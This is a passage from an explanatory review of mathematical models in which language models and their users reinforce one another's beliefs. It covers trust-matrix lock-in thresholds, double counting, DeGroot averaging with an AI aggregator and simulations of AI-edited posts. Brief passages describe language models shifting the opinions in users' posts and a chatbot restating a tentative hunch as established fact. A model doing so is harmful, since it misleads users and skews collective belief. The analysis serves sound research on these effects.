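- If ρ(**W**) < 1, then with probability 1 every agent's belief converges to μ.
- If ρ(**W**) > 1, then for at least one agent the probability of converging to μ is zero.

A corollary applies this to the language model and its users. They all converge to the truth with probability 1 when κ is at most 1, but each has probability 0 of doing so when κ is above 1.

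As printed, both results refer to μ̂, the private mean, when they should refer to ν̂, the mean of the aggregate belief. The private mean is a plain average of independent measurements, so it converges to μ whatever anyone else says. The proof concerns ν̂, and the theorem makes sense only for that mean. In this model, then, even under lock-in, each user's own measurements eventually average out to the right answer, but they get so little weight relative to what everyone else reports that the user believes something else.

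The proof begins by tracing where an agent's precision comes from. Applying the equation for precision over and over gives

$$\mathbf{q}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{k=0}^{t}(t-k)\,\mathbf{W}^k\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The term with *k* = 0 is each agent's own evidence. The term with *k* = 1 is evidence that reached her directly from whoever measured it, the term with *k* = 2 is evidence that came through one other agent, and so on. In the long run, each further step multiplies a term by about ρ, which leaves three possibilities:

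- Below the threshold, long chains of hearsay fade away, and total precision grows linearly, in proportion to *t*.
- At the threshold, they don't fade. The sum behaves like *t* + (*t* − 1) + (*t* − 2) and so on, and precision grows quadratically, in proportion to *t*². The two gardeners with a trust of 1 are at this point, and their claims are exactly *t*(*t* + 1)/2.
- Above the threshold, the longest chains carry the most weight, and precision grows exponentially, like ρ<sup>*t*</sup>.

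An agent's private precision grows linearly in all three cases, so we can work out the share of her belief that rests on her own measurements. Below the threshold, that share settles at a fixed level. At the threshold, it shrinks towards zero, yet she still reaches the truth. For the two gardeners, the share is 2/(*t* + 1), so each season they replace that fraction of the old mixture with private averages that are by now very nearly right. The fractions get smaller, but their sum grows without limit, so the gardeners eventually replace all of the old error.

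Above the threshold, the fractions shrink exponentially and their total is finite. Part of the early mixture therefore stays in the belief for good. The belief that an agent ends up with is a weighted average of everyone's private means from each round, and the weight on round *k* is proportional to *k*ρ<sup>−*k*</sup>. For the gardeners with a trust of 1.5, the first ten seasons contribute 92% of the final belief, and all the seasons after that, however many there are, contribute 8%. (The weights in the printed proof fall much faster than this. That exaggerates how early the belief freezes, but the conclusion still holds.)

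The last step relies on the remaining error being a continuous random quantity, so the probability that it is exactly zero is nil. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because even a one-second error in a bean's sprouting time would count as a failure to converge. The theorem doesn't show how large the error is likely to be.

Above the threshold, the result holds for every agent and not just for one if everyone's belief can reach everyone else, directly or through others. Qiu and colleagues give a different condition, that **W** is invertible (a technical condition on matrices), but this isn't quite enough. Suppose two pairs of gardeners never hear of each other, and one pair has a mutual trust of 2 and the other of 0.5. The combined matrix is invertible and its spectral radius is 2, but the second pair still finds the truth. A language model and its users meet the first condition,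 so the corollary still holds.

The corollary also extends to users who differ from one another and whose trust changes over time. A sum over all users replaces κ, and each user contributes the language model's trust in them multiplied by their trust in the language model. If the sum always exceeds some constant greater than 1, and trust changes slowly enough, the false convergence still occurs. Individual sceptics therefore don't protect the group if enough other people both listen to the language model and influence it.

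Of the three claims in the hypothesis, only the one about false beliefs depends on the threshold. Users' beliefs converge in this model whatever κ is. Below the threshold they converge on the truth, and above it on the language model's last output. Overconfidence can also occur below the threshold. If the two gardeners had a mutual trust of 0.95, which makes κ about 0.9, they would eventually reach the right answer, but by the twentieth season each would claim a precision of about 156, although together they had sown only 40 trays.

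### The published simulation

Qiu and colleagues checked the corollary by simulating the equations fifteen times each with κ at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 0.9, the group's belief converged towards the truth. At 1.0, it still tended towards the truth, but the agents were overconfident. At 1.1, every run converged to a false value. The runs also ended at different values, as expected if the final belief depends on chance errors in the early rounds.

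The simulation confirms the algebra and shows that the outcome changes over a narrow range of κ. But its agents follow the equations exactly, so it provides no evidence about how people or language models behave. The caption to the plots also omits the number of agents and the size of the measurement noise, so a reader can't judge whether the false values were far from the truth relative to the error in a single measurement.

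### Data incest and belief propagation

*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) takes the idea of data incest, or double counting, from work on sensor networks and applies it to online reviews. In its example, a customer gives a restaurant a poor rating. A second customer reads it, is swayed, and also gives a poor rating. The first customer then returns to the site, sees that somebody else agrees, and posts another poor rating. She has mistaken her own opinion for independent support, so the resulting estimate is biased and overconfident.

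Those customers pass on less than the agents in the trust-matrix model do, because a star rating shows only a choice from a short list, not how sure the reviewer is. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy consider only a finite number of rounds and leave open where beliefs end up in the long run. Qiu and colleagues analyze the long run and add the threshold that separates loops that correct themselves from loops that don't. Unlike the trust-matrix model, Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's model includes a website administrator who can see who has read whose ratings. They show that for some patterns of communication, though not all, the administrator can then remove the repetition exactly.

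*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) illustrates how data incest can arise among language-model agents that update their beliefs at different times. Huang and colleagues connect it with exchanges between people and AI.

Networks of sensors or robots that pool their estimates have the same problem when one of them receives its own data back from the others. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) calls this "rumor propagation" or double counting. A common safeguard is covariance intersection, a way of combining estimates when nobody knows how much they overlap. It takes a weighted average of the precisions, whereas the usual rule adds them. In the third season, a gardener who had three trays and heard her neighbour claim a precision of 3 would stay at 3 instead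 of rising to 6. Repeated data could never inflate her confidence, but she would get no credit for the two trays in her neighbour's report that were new to her. The paper makes the same criticism of the method in general, describing it as often too conservative.

Qiu and colleagues also compare their model with belief propagation, an algorithm that computes probabilities in a network by passing messages between neighbouring nodes. Each node's message to a neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour has just sent it, a safeguard the trust-matrix model lacks. This makes every answer exact if only one path connects any two nodes, but in a network with loops, evidence can still return to a node by a longer route. *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology* (Weiss and Freeman, 1999) proves that, for normally distributed quantities, if the messages in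 a network with loops settle down, the computed means are correct but the variances are generally wrong.

Below its threshold, the trust-matrix model ends up in much the same condition, in that the agents reach the right estimate but with the wrong precision. In the long run, they overcount the evidence from almost every round by the same factor, so the average doesn't shift. Above the threshold, early evidence has more rounds to multiply than late evidence, and this uneven counting keeps the average away from the truth.

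The two thresholds are also similar. According to *Orbit-Product Representation and Correction of Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2009), the algorithm is sure to converge if a matrix built from the strengths of the links between variables has a spectral radius below 1. In both cases the calculation adds up contributions along every walk through the network, including walks that double back, and a spectral radius below 1 guarantees that the total is finite. *Feedback Message Passing for Inference in Gaussian Graphical Models* (2011) explains that the variances are wrong because belief propagation includes only some of the walks needed to compute them, although it includes all those needed for the means.

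Belief propagation would give exact answers for the language model and its users, because they form a hub with spokes, with only one path between any two of them. All of the double counting in the corollary comes from one side repeating back what the other has just told it. It would disappear if users told the language model only what they had measured themselves and the language model left each user's own reports out of its answer to that user. Most of the benefit would come from the change in what users report. If they reported only their private beliefs, the language model would count every tray once, and a gardener could double count only her own evidence.

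## How large the locked-in error is, and which assumptions it needs

The theorem counts even a one-second error as a failure to converge, so it matters how far off a population is likely to be. Qiu and colleagues don't calculate this, so the error sizes given here come from solving their equations by hand. Anyone can check them by iterating the equations in a spreadsheet.

### Early measurements carry most of the weight

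Above the threshold, every measurement keeps circulating, and the weight it has gathered grows by a factor of about ρ each round. A measurement taken one round later has had one round fewer to grow, so it ends up with less weight by that same factor. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives the share of the final belief that comes from measurements taken in round *r*:

$$w_r = \left(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\right)\rho^{-(r-1)}$$

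(The weights *k*ρ<sup>−*k*</sup> given earlier were for private means. A private mean contains all of an agent's measurements so far, which is why the two formulas differ.)

If there are one language model and a hundred users (*N* = 101), and both trusts are 0.11, then ρ is 1.1, only slightly above the threshold. The first round supplies about 9% of the final belief, the first ten rounds 61%, and the first 25 rounds 91%. All later rounds together supply the remaining 9%, however long the users go on measuring.

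To find out how much accuracy the uneven weights cost, we add up their squares, which gives (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1). If each round contains the equivalent of *n* equally weighted measurements, the typical error of the final belief is therefore

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\rho-1}{\rho+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}}$$

With ρ at 1.1, the fraction (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1) is 1/21, so an endless series of rounds gives only as much accuracy as 21 evenly weighted ones. Within each round, the language model's measurement also ends up with ten times the weight of any one user's, because a hundred users repeat it, while each user's report goes only to the language model. A round of 101 measurements is therefore only as informative as about 60 evenly weighted ones. The final belief is as accurate as an even average of about 1,270 measurements, and its typical error is 0.028σ, or 2.8% of the standard deviation of a single measurement.

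If trays of beans scatter by two days, the typical error is 81 minutes. That would make no difference to any gardener, but the users and the language model are far too confident. After 100 rounds, the stated uncertainty in the sprouting time (one standard deviation) is about three minutes for each user and about one minute for the language model. The typical error is then about 26 times a user's stated uncertainty and about 80 times the language model's.

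The "false" belief is also more accurate than what most users could have managed alone. A gardener who ignored everybody would still have a typical error of 4.8 hours after 100 trays, and she would need about 1,270 trays to match the locked-in belief. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) studies an AI that feeds a summary of people's beliefs back to them. It measures how far the long-run consensus lies from an efficient use of everyone's information, with and without the AI, so the AI can narrow or widen the gap. In the trust-matrix model, the result of a similar comparison depends on when we make it. Users are better off inside the loop than alone for more than a thousand rounds. After that they are worse off, because their own measurements would have kept improving their estimates.

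### A much stronger loop

Suppose everyone takes everyone else's stated precision at face value, so that both trusts are 1. With a hundred users, ρ is then 10, and the formula puts 90% of the weight on the first round. The formula is only roughly accurate when ρ is this large, because reports take two rounds to travel from the language model to the users and back, and beliefs in odd and even rounds come from different reports.

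In round 2, all hundred users get the language model's first measurement. In round 3, the language model gets it back from each of them and counts it a hundred times. In round 4, that one measurement makes up a third of every user's belief. The share hardly changes in later even rounds, and the typical error stays at about 0.33σ, or 16 hours for the beans. In odd rounds, about 96% of a user's belief rests on the users' own early measurements. There are a hundred of those in each round, so the error is smaller, about 0.1σ, or just under five hours.

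By the tenth round, each user is as confident as if she had measured 307 million trays, although the whole group has taken only 1,010 measurements. She believes she knows the sprouting time to within ten seconds. A gardener who had listened to nobody would have a typical error of 15 hours by then, slightly smaller than that of the users in the loop.

In this model, the error couldn't get much larger. The final belief is always a weighted average of honest measurements, so its typical error can't exceed that of a single measurement, which is two days for the beans. A population could reach that limit only if its whole belief came from one tray.

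This limits what the theorem can explain. In geocentrism, the factual example that Qiu and colleagues use, everyone saw the sun cross the sky and was misled in the same direction. People weren't averaging accurate observations with slightly wrong weights. If every measurement shares a bias, for example because all the gardeners sow in cold soil, beliefs settle on the biased value even below the threshold. Lock-in could make such an error harder to correct, but something else has to cause it.

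### Why agreement is an ambiguous sign

Researchers studying real people can detect growing agreement much more easily than error. But in the trust-matrix model, growing agreement doesn't show whether a group is learning or locking in an error. The table compares three groups, each with a hundred gardeners and one language model, after 100 rounds. All figures are standard deviations.

| Trust on each side | κ | Spread between users | A user's actual error | Uncertainty a user claims |
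|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 55 minutes | 66 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 2 seconds | 81 minutes | 3 minutes |

In round 1, the spread between gardeners is two days in all three groups. It falls even in the group whose members ignore one another, because they are all learning about the same bean. It falls further with a trust of 0.09, and furthest with a trust of 0.11, although only the 0.09 group is converging on the truth. After 100 rounds, the errors in these two groups are still similar. By round 10,000, the typical error has shrunk to about six minutes in the group below the threshold (0.09) but is still 81 minutes in the group above it (0.11).

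The speed of convergence gives some evidence of whether the threshold has been crossed. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds below the threshold and exponentially above it. But a researcher would have to know what counts as a round in real life to use this, and people might also converge quickly because somebody had published a very good answer.

A better test would compare two groups that never influence each other, each with its own language model. The groups would lock in on different values. At a trust of 0.11, they would typically disagree by almost two hours, although users in both groups claimed to be accurate to within three minutes. At a trust of 0.09, they would disagree by about an hour and a half, which is less than their stated uncertainty implies. A single comparison wouldn't be enough, because some groups below the threshold are also overconfident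 and would disagree by more than they expected. Their disagreement would keep shrinking as they kept measuring, while the gap between two locked-in groups would never close. The test needs at least two language models that don't learn from the same people, and it would miss any bias that both groups shared.

In a different kind of model, agents also came to agree more without becoming noticeably more or less prone to error. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 agents who repeatedly solve a problem alone, accept an AI's answer, or use the AI and check its answer. The agents revise their trust in the AI as they go, and in some versions they also learn from their neighbours' experience. Learning from neighbours made the agents' levels of trust much more alike, but it had almost no effect on overreliance, a score for accepting faulty answers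 without checking. That score stayed between 0.30 and 0.31 in both of the network shapes used to connect the agents.

Biswas also proves a simple version of this result for a DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others. If everyone gives out and receives the same total weight, the population's average opinion stays fixed and the spread around it never grows. If the group reaches complete agreement, everyone therefore holds the initial average opinion, including any error in it.

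### Overconfidence has no threshold

Overconfidence can start well below the threshold for persistent errors. Suppose the language model accepts its hundred users' stated precision in full (λ1 = 1), while they discount its stated precision two-hundredfold (λ2 = 0.005). Loop strength is then 0.5, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. In the long run, the language model gives all 101 participants' measurements equal weight, which is the best possible average, but it counts each measurement twice. Its stated precision is therefore about twice what it should be, which makes its stated margin of error about 30% too narrow.

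Its users, by contrast, are underconfident. A user's estimate improves by about 3.9 trays' worth of accuracy each round, but she claims only about 2.0, because she discounts the language model far more than its double counting warrants. Discounting and double counting have opposite effects on confidence, so the same group can contain both overconfident and underconfident participants. The users with a trust of 0.09 in the table above are also underconfident.

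When λ1 is 1, the language model overstates its precision by a factor of 1/(1 − κ) in the long run. The factor is 2 at a loop strength κ of 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. Overconfidence grows continuously as the loop approaches the threshold, so evidence that a chatbot or its users are overconfident doesn't show that their loop has passed it.

### Whether trust adds up

The threshold is easy to pass with a hundred users because the language model adds their stated precisions together. If it averaged them instead, λ1 would be 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users would cancel out, and loop strength would equal λ2. Lock-in would then require λ2 to be above 1, which is a much stronger condition than two trusts of just over 0.1. Every user would have to treat the language model's answer as more reliable than its stated precision implied, and more reliable than her own belief.

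Adding is correct when users' errors are independent and averaging is correct when users all repeat the same thing, but real users are somewhere in between. If the errors of any two users have a correlation of one half, the formula for dependent sources gives a hundred reports the weight of about two independent ones. A language model that weighted them accordingly would have a λ1 of about 0.02, and lock-in would require λ2 above about 0.5. The loop also makes users' errors more alike as it runs, so a discount that was right at first would soon be too small.

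Nobody has measured which of these descriptions fits a chatbot. Training on a thousand conversations that agree probably produces a firmer answer than training on one, but probably not a thousand times firmer. The experiments on advice-taking don't determine the value of λ2 either, because they measured how often people changed an answer, and that rate doesn't convert to a multiplier on stated precision.

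Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, have each person divide a fixed amount of attention among their sources, with shares that add up to 1. Adding people to the network therefore doesn't amplify an error by itself. They represent amplification with a separate number and attribute it to things like resharing and ranking algorithms. This makes it obvious that amplification is an assumption, which is harder to see in the trust-matrix model, where it comes from letting trust accumulate with each extra user.

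The condition is also strict when there is only one user. Loop strength is then λ1λ2, which must exceed 1, so at least one side must multiply the other's stated precision by more than 1. If the user halves the chatbot's stated precision, the chatbot must more than double hers. It might do this by restating a tentative hunch as an established fact. Lock-in can occur with any number of agents, as Qiu and colleagues say, but the trust it takes depends heavily on the number. Personalising a chatbot could move a group from above the threshold to below it.

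Any error that did lock in would be larger, though, because fewer people would have contributed measurements. With one user and trusts of 1.1 on both sides, ρ is again 1.1, but the typical error for the beans is 7.4 hours, versus 81 minutes for the large group.

### Users who find out, and trust that falls

Users in the model never discover that the language model has learned from them. If they did, they could prevent lock-in by all dividing their trust by slightly more than κ, without working out exactly which evidence was repeated. That is a cut of about 17% when both trusts are 0.11. When both are 1, users would have to cut their trust a hundredfold, and a vague awareness that chatbots learn from people probably wouldn't lead them to do that.

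Experience could teach them to trust it less, but only if the error is large enough to notice. When ρ is 1.1, a gardener would need about 5,000 of her own trays to distinguish an 81-minute error from chance, using a gap of two standard errors as the criterion. When ρ is 10, she would need only about 36 trays to detect the 16-hour error in even rounds. She could also detect the problem by keeping notes, since her estimate would typically jump by about 16 hours from one round to the next while she claimed it was accurate to within seconds. Weak loops could therefore go on for much longer without anyone noticing, and the strongest loops are the least believable as descriptions of people who can change their minds about a source.

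Noticing an error also requires somebody to check. In Biswas's simulation, agents learn whether an AI answer was right only if they verify it, while using an answer unchecked gives them a weaker and overly favourable impression. When agents could see how many of their neighbours used the AI without checking, and were more drawn to unchecked use the more common it was, overreliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. Showing agents when their neighbours did check reversed the effect. These results come from assumed rules of behaviour, not data on people, but they show how trust could persist even when checking would reveal errors.

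If trust did fall, the modeled populations would recover well. If the users with trusts of 0.11 halve their trust in the language model after round 100, loop strength drops to about 0.6, and the old confidence shrinks as it circulates. After about thirty more rounds, it makes up less than half of a user's belief, and after fifty, less than 1%.

A complete break would work even faster. If users ignored the language model for two consecutive rounds, all the inflated confidence would disappear, because participants rebuild their aggregate beliefs every round and old errors carry over only through the reports they exchange. If users then trusted the model as before, the group would lock in again, but on a belief backed by everything people had measured in the meantime. The typical error would be roughly 35 minutes instead of 81.

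Qiu and colleagues formally define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it is irreversible only while trust stays high. Real people remember what they used to believe and may defend it, so the model probably makes recovery look too easy. It also leaves out anything that would make people more sceptical as the stakes rise. It does suggest that trusting a language model late, when people already have plenty of evidence of their own, damages a group's beliefs less than trusting it early.

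### Independent evidence for the language model

Qiu and colleagues mention two forces that work against lock-in: models acquire some abilities independently of people, and people check facts themselves. They leave open how these forces interact with the feedback loop, but the equations give part of the answer.

Suppose the language model's measurement in each round is worth a hundred trays instead of one, perhaps because it has access to a research station. The threshold stays the same because κ depends only on the trusts and the number of users. With both trusts at 0.11, the typical locked-in error falls from 81 minutes to about 57. But if the language model had ignored its users and relied only on the research station's data, it would have been within 29 minutes of the truth by round 100.

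Evidence that arrives late has even less effect. If the original language model received the results of a thousand-tray trial after round 100, they would be weighed against a belief that counts as 8.3 million trays of evidence. The model's estimate would at first move only about 0.01% of the way towards the trial's result. Confidence grows by a tenth every round, so a steady flow of evidence can't overcome it. The flow would have to grow by more than a tenth every round.

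Independent evidence, such as checked results, could make a bigger difference if developers trained models on it instead of on users' opinions. λ1 would then fall, and the loop could drop below the threshold. Lock-in therefore depends less on how much a language model learns from other sources than on how heavily it still relies on its users' opinions.

### Trust that varies over time

The discussion so far has mostly treated trust as fixed. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for a trust matrix that changes from round to round. If the spectral radius always stays above some constant greater than 1, and the matrix changes slowly enough, no agent's belief converges to the truth. The theorem also requires the non-zero trusts to stay within fixed limits and the agents' relative influence to shift only slightly. How slowly the matrix must change depends on all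 these limits, but the theorem gives no formula for it, so nobody could use the theorem to decide whether trust in a real chatbot was changing slowly enough.

The proof relies on a result from M. Artzrouni's 1991 paper *On the growth of infinite products of slowly varying primitive matrices*. When a fixed primitive matrix is repeatedly multiplied by itself, every entry eventually grows by the same factor at each step, the matrix's spectral radius. Artzrouni's result extends this to matrices that change gradually. Qiu and colleagues use it to show that confidence grows without limit even though trust keeps changing.

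The difficulty is that the trust matrix for one language model and its users is not primitive. *Asymptotic expansions of solutions to Markov renewal equations* (2025) calls a matrix without negative entries primitive if some power of it has only positive entries. In a trust matrix, this means that a report from any agent could reach every agent in the same number of rounds. But a user's report can reach the language model only after an odd number of rounds and the users only after an even number, so every power of the matrix contains zeros.

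The eigenvalues also show that the matrix for one language model is not primitive. In a primitive matrix, the largest eigenvalue is greater in absolute value than every other, a standard fact that *Arithmetic growth in partially commutative semigroups of endomorphisms* (2026) also uses. The matrix for one language model has eigenvalues ρ and −ρ, which are equal in absolute value. The eigenvalue −ρ makes beliefs swing between odd and even rounds. Bos and Bosi require their own network to be primitive and explain in a footnote that this rules out such oscillation.

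Qiu and colleagues nevertheless apply the theorem to one language model whose users differ from one another and change their trust over time. The printed proof of this corollary doesn't work, because it lists both eigenvalues but treats the gap between ρ and the rest as large, which is true only if the comparison includes the minus sign.

The conclusion can probably be proved without Artzrouni's result by following the loop two rounds at a time. Over two rounds, the confidence the language model passes to users returns to it multiplied by the sum, over all users, of each user's trust in the language model times the language model's trust in that user one round later. If trust changes slowly, this sum is very close to the one in the corollary, which always exceeds a constant greater than 1. The circulating confidence therefore grows exponentially, early evidence keeps a permanent share of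 the belief, and the rest of the original argument still holds.

The result for fixed trust, including the threshold at κ = 1, has its own proof, so neither it nor the error sizes calculated from it depend on any of this.

Another corollary in the appendix covers groups in which every agent receives the same total trust from the others. It describes the trust matrix as left stochastic, which normally means that each column adds up to 1, and also requires a spectral radius above 1. No matrix can satisfy both conditions, because a left stochastic matrix has a spectral radius of exactly 1. The corollary makes sense if the columns all add up to the same number greater than 1. Even then, it doesn't apply to a language model and its users, because it requires that for any two agents, some third agent trusts both, and nobody in that group trusts both the language model and a user. Qiu and colleagues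 also doubt that equal trust is realistic on social media, where a few accounts have most of the influence.

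## Models in which an AI retrains on average opinion

The DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, keeps trust from accumulating with each extra user. As in Bos and Bosi's network, each person's shares of attention add up to 1, and in every round people replace their opinions with the weighted average of what their sources think. With everyone's opinions in a column **p** and their shares of attention in a table **T**, the whole model is

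$$\mathbf{p}(t+1) = \mathbf{T}\,\mathbf{p}(t)$$

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each sow one tray of the bean, and the trays take 10, 13 and 16 days. Ana gives half her attention to her own opinion and a quarter to each of the others. Ben and Cleo each give half to their own opinion and half to Ana's, and never talk to each other.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| 1 | 12.25 | 11.50 | 13.00 |
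| 2 | 12.25 | 11.88 | 12.63 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 12.06 | 12.44 |
| Eventually | 12.25 | 12.25 | 12.25 |

The three trays are equally good, so the group should settle on their average of 13 days. It settles on 12.25 instead because Ana's tray makes up half of the final opinion. Her tray gets that much weight because two people listen to her, and she counts her own figure again when they repeat it.

In 2003, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel called this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". They showed that a person's influence on a group depends on how well connected they are as well as how good their information is. Golub and Jackson showed in 2010 that the bias can be harmless in a large network. If everyone's share of the total influence shrinks toward zero as the network grows, the consensus approaches the truth.

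### An AI that averages everyone's beliefs

A chatbot that everyone consults is about as well connected as anything could be. Daron Acemoglu, Tianyi Lin, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius worked out what it does to a DeGroot network in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. (They circulated the paper in March 2026 as an MIT working paper that had not been through peer review, and revised it in April.) Each person in their model gets one noisy, unbiased signal about an unknown number at the start, and no further evidence ever arrives. The AI has no evidence of its own. It computes a weighted average of people's current beliefs and mixes it with its previous answer *a*:

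$$a(t+1) = \gamma\,a(t) + (1-\gamma)\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t)$$

People then divide their attention between one another and the AI:

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t) + \beta_i\,a(t)$$

The training weight α<sub>i</sub> is person *i*'s share of the training data, and the adoption weight β<sub>i</sub> is the share of attention that *i* gives to the AI. The refresh rate depends on γ, the share of its previous answer that the AI keeps at each update, so a low γ means fast retraining. (The paper's symbol for γ is ρ, but it has nothing to do with the spectral radius.)

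As long as everyone's opinion can reach everyone else and nobody listens only to the AI, the group reaches a consensus. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the plain average of the original signals. A gap of zero means the group has made the best possible use of what its members knew, though the consensus may still be wrong.

### A village and a hamlet

A small example shows how the AI can widen or narrow the gap. A village has four gardeners, and a nearby hamlet has two. By chance, the village's trays average 12 days and the hamlet's 15, so the average across all six gardeners is 13. Two gardeners in the same place are ten times as likely to be in contact as two in different places. A villager therefore gives about 95% of her attention to the village, and a gardener in the hamlet gives about 83% to the hamlet.

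Without an AI, the village's trays end up with 78% of the influence, when they should have two-thirds. The group settles on 12.67 days, eight hours off the estimate that the correct weighting would give.

If we add an AI whose training data represent each gardener equally, and anyone who uses it gives it three-quarters of their attention, the paper's equations lead to the consensus shown in the table.

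| Who uses the AI | Fast retraining (γ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.67 days | 12.67 days |
| Everybody | 12.95 days | 13.00 days |
| Only the hamlet | 12.38 days | 12.91 days |
| Only the village | 13.44 days | 13.02 days |

The fast AI works well if everybody uses it. If only the hamlet does, the gap almost doubles, to 15 hours. The hamlet's gardeners get mostly village opinion from the AI, while the villagers keep listening to one another, so most of what the hamlet knew is lost. If only the village uses the AI, the error is in the opposite direction.

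With fast retraining, changing the training weights can fix either problem but not both. When the villagers ignore the AI, the gap narrows only if the village supplies less than about 31% of the training data. When the villagers rely on the AI almost completely and the hamlet ignores it, the gap narrows only if the village supplies more than about 74%. With slow retraining, any village share between about 56% and 76% narrows the gap, no matter who uses the AI.

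The main theorem extends this to a range of networks. It concerns training weights that improve learning at every level of segregation within some range and for every combination of adoption weights in the two groups. Some range of training weights does this when γ is above a threshold, but none does below it. To prove this, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues show that the helpful weights in each possible environment form an interval, so the weights that always help are those in all the intervals. As γ rises, the lowest upper limit of these intervals rises and the highest lower limit falls. The intervals have no weights in common when γ is at most one half, but they have some in common when γ is close enough to 1.

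The threshold can be very high. For the village and hamlet, it is about 0.90 according to the formulas in the paper's appendix. If the training weights must also work at every level of segregation from 5 to 41 (the example used 10), it rises to about 0.98, and half of an old answer is then still present after 34 rounds. Nobody knows how long a round of conversation lasts compared with the gap between model releases, so it is hard to judge how slow that is in practice.

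The standard is also strict, since real adoption patterns don't cover every possible combination. An appendix to the paper shows that some range of training weights always helps if the network and the adoption weights are known, however fast the AI updates. The theorem therefore depends as much on not knowing them as on the AI's speed, and a developer with good data on who uses its chatbot would have an easier problem.

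The theorem also doesn't determine how many days off the group will be. The gap is a share of the difference between the two groups' averages, which is small in large groups because independent errors nearly cancel. With a million gardeners in one group and half a million in the other, the averages would typically differ by about three and a half minutes, and even the 15-hour gap in the table would shrink to less than a minute. In a large population, the learning gap matters only if members of one group share information, or an error, that the other group lacks.

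### Why early evidence helps here and hurts in the trust matrix

Slow retraining helps mainly because the AI's first answer is a weighted average of people's original signals, before anyone has talked to anyone else. If the AI's answer hardly changes after that, people keep hearing it until they agree with it. As γ approaches 1, the consensus approaches the AI's first answer, and the network's effect on the consensus disappears.

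In the trust-matrix model, by contrast, lasting early evidence does harm because it crowds out later measurements. The DeGroot version has no later measurements, so the theorem doesn't account for this harm. A slow AI could therefore be a mistake wherever new evidence matters.

The two models also support different parts of the lock-in hypothesis. In the DeGroot version, averaging makes beliefs converge with or without the AI, so the model can't show that AI causes convergence. Nobody in it has a precision, so it doesn't represent confidence. No new evidence arrives either, so it can't show whether the group would resist any. Double counting still occurs, as it did when Ben repeated Ana's figure to her, but it produces unequal influence instead of excess certainty. The model has no equivalent of the trust threshold because total attention is fixed. It still supports the claim that the shared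 belief can be wrong, which here depends on how fast the AI updates and whose opinions it amplifies.

### Segregation and extra weight for minorities

Whether giving a minority more weight in the training data works as a correction depends on how segregated the groups are. These results are for the case where both groups rely on the AI equally.

If the training data lean far enough towards the majority, the AI always makes learning worse, and the gap grows with segregation. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, this happens once the majority's share of the data passes 80%.

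If the data lean towards the minority and people rely on the AI only moderately, the AI helps at intermediate levels of segregation and does harm at lower and higher levels. Suppose the village supplies only 40% of the data, everyone gives the AI a fifth of their attention, and γ is 0.5. The AI then narrows the gap when people are between about 2.4 and 10 times as likely to be in contact with someone from their own place. The correction overshoots in a better-mixed population because the village had little excess influence to begin with. In a more segregated one, the two groups have too little contact to offset the AI's lean towards the hamlet.

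### One AI for everything, or one for each topic

Different groups often know about different things. In the paper's last model, the village has evidence only about one topic and the hamlet only about another. People with no evidence on a topic start with a belief of 0, and the informed group's evidence points to 1. The closer the consensus gets to 1, the more of that group's knowledge it retains.

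Without an AI, the village's topic reaches 0.78 and the hamlet's only 0.22. Each topic can instead have its own local AI, trained only on the group informed about that topic. If that group gives the AI three-quarters of its attention and the other group gives it a quarter, the topics reach about 0.96 and 0.85, even with fast retraining (γ = 0.1). *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* proves that local AIs improve learning on both topics at any retraining speed, provided that each group relies on the AI for its own topic more than the other group does.

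Replacing the local AIs with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. A global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so whatever influence the village gains, the hamlet loses. The two results therefore always add up to 1, while with local AIs they always add up to more than 1.

This assumes that the global AI can't adjust its weights to the topic. A large language model might learn to rely on the hamlet's gardeners about beans and the village's about drains. The starting belief of 0 also makes pooling look worse than it might be, because people who know nothing about a topic are counted as having a definite opinion instead of being left out of the average.

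### An AI that edits what people say to each other

An AI can make opinions more alike without retraining on them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while keeping their meaning. The models tended to shift the opinions in a consistent direction. Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards support on every topic tested except atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so people who use different products may still have their posts shifted in similar directions.

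Tsirtsis and colleagues then put an AI editor into a relative of the DeGroot model that Friedkin and Johnsen developed. People in this version never give up their original opinion entirely. It keeps a fixed share of the weight, *s*, and the rest goes to what they hear from others. In the simplest case, the AI moves every post a fraction *d* of the way towards one fixed position. If everyone is equally stubborn and gives out as much influence as they receive, the average opinion ends up shifted by

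$$\frac{1-s}{s+(1-s)\,d}$$

times the average shift from editing everyone's original opinion once. With *s* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.1, the factor is 1.9, because people respond to edited posts by writing new ones that the AI edits again. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times the size of the one-off bias.

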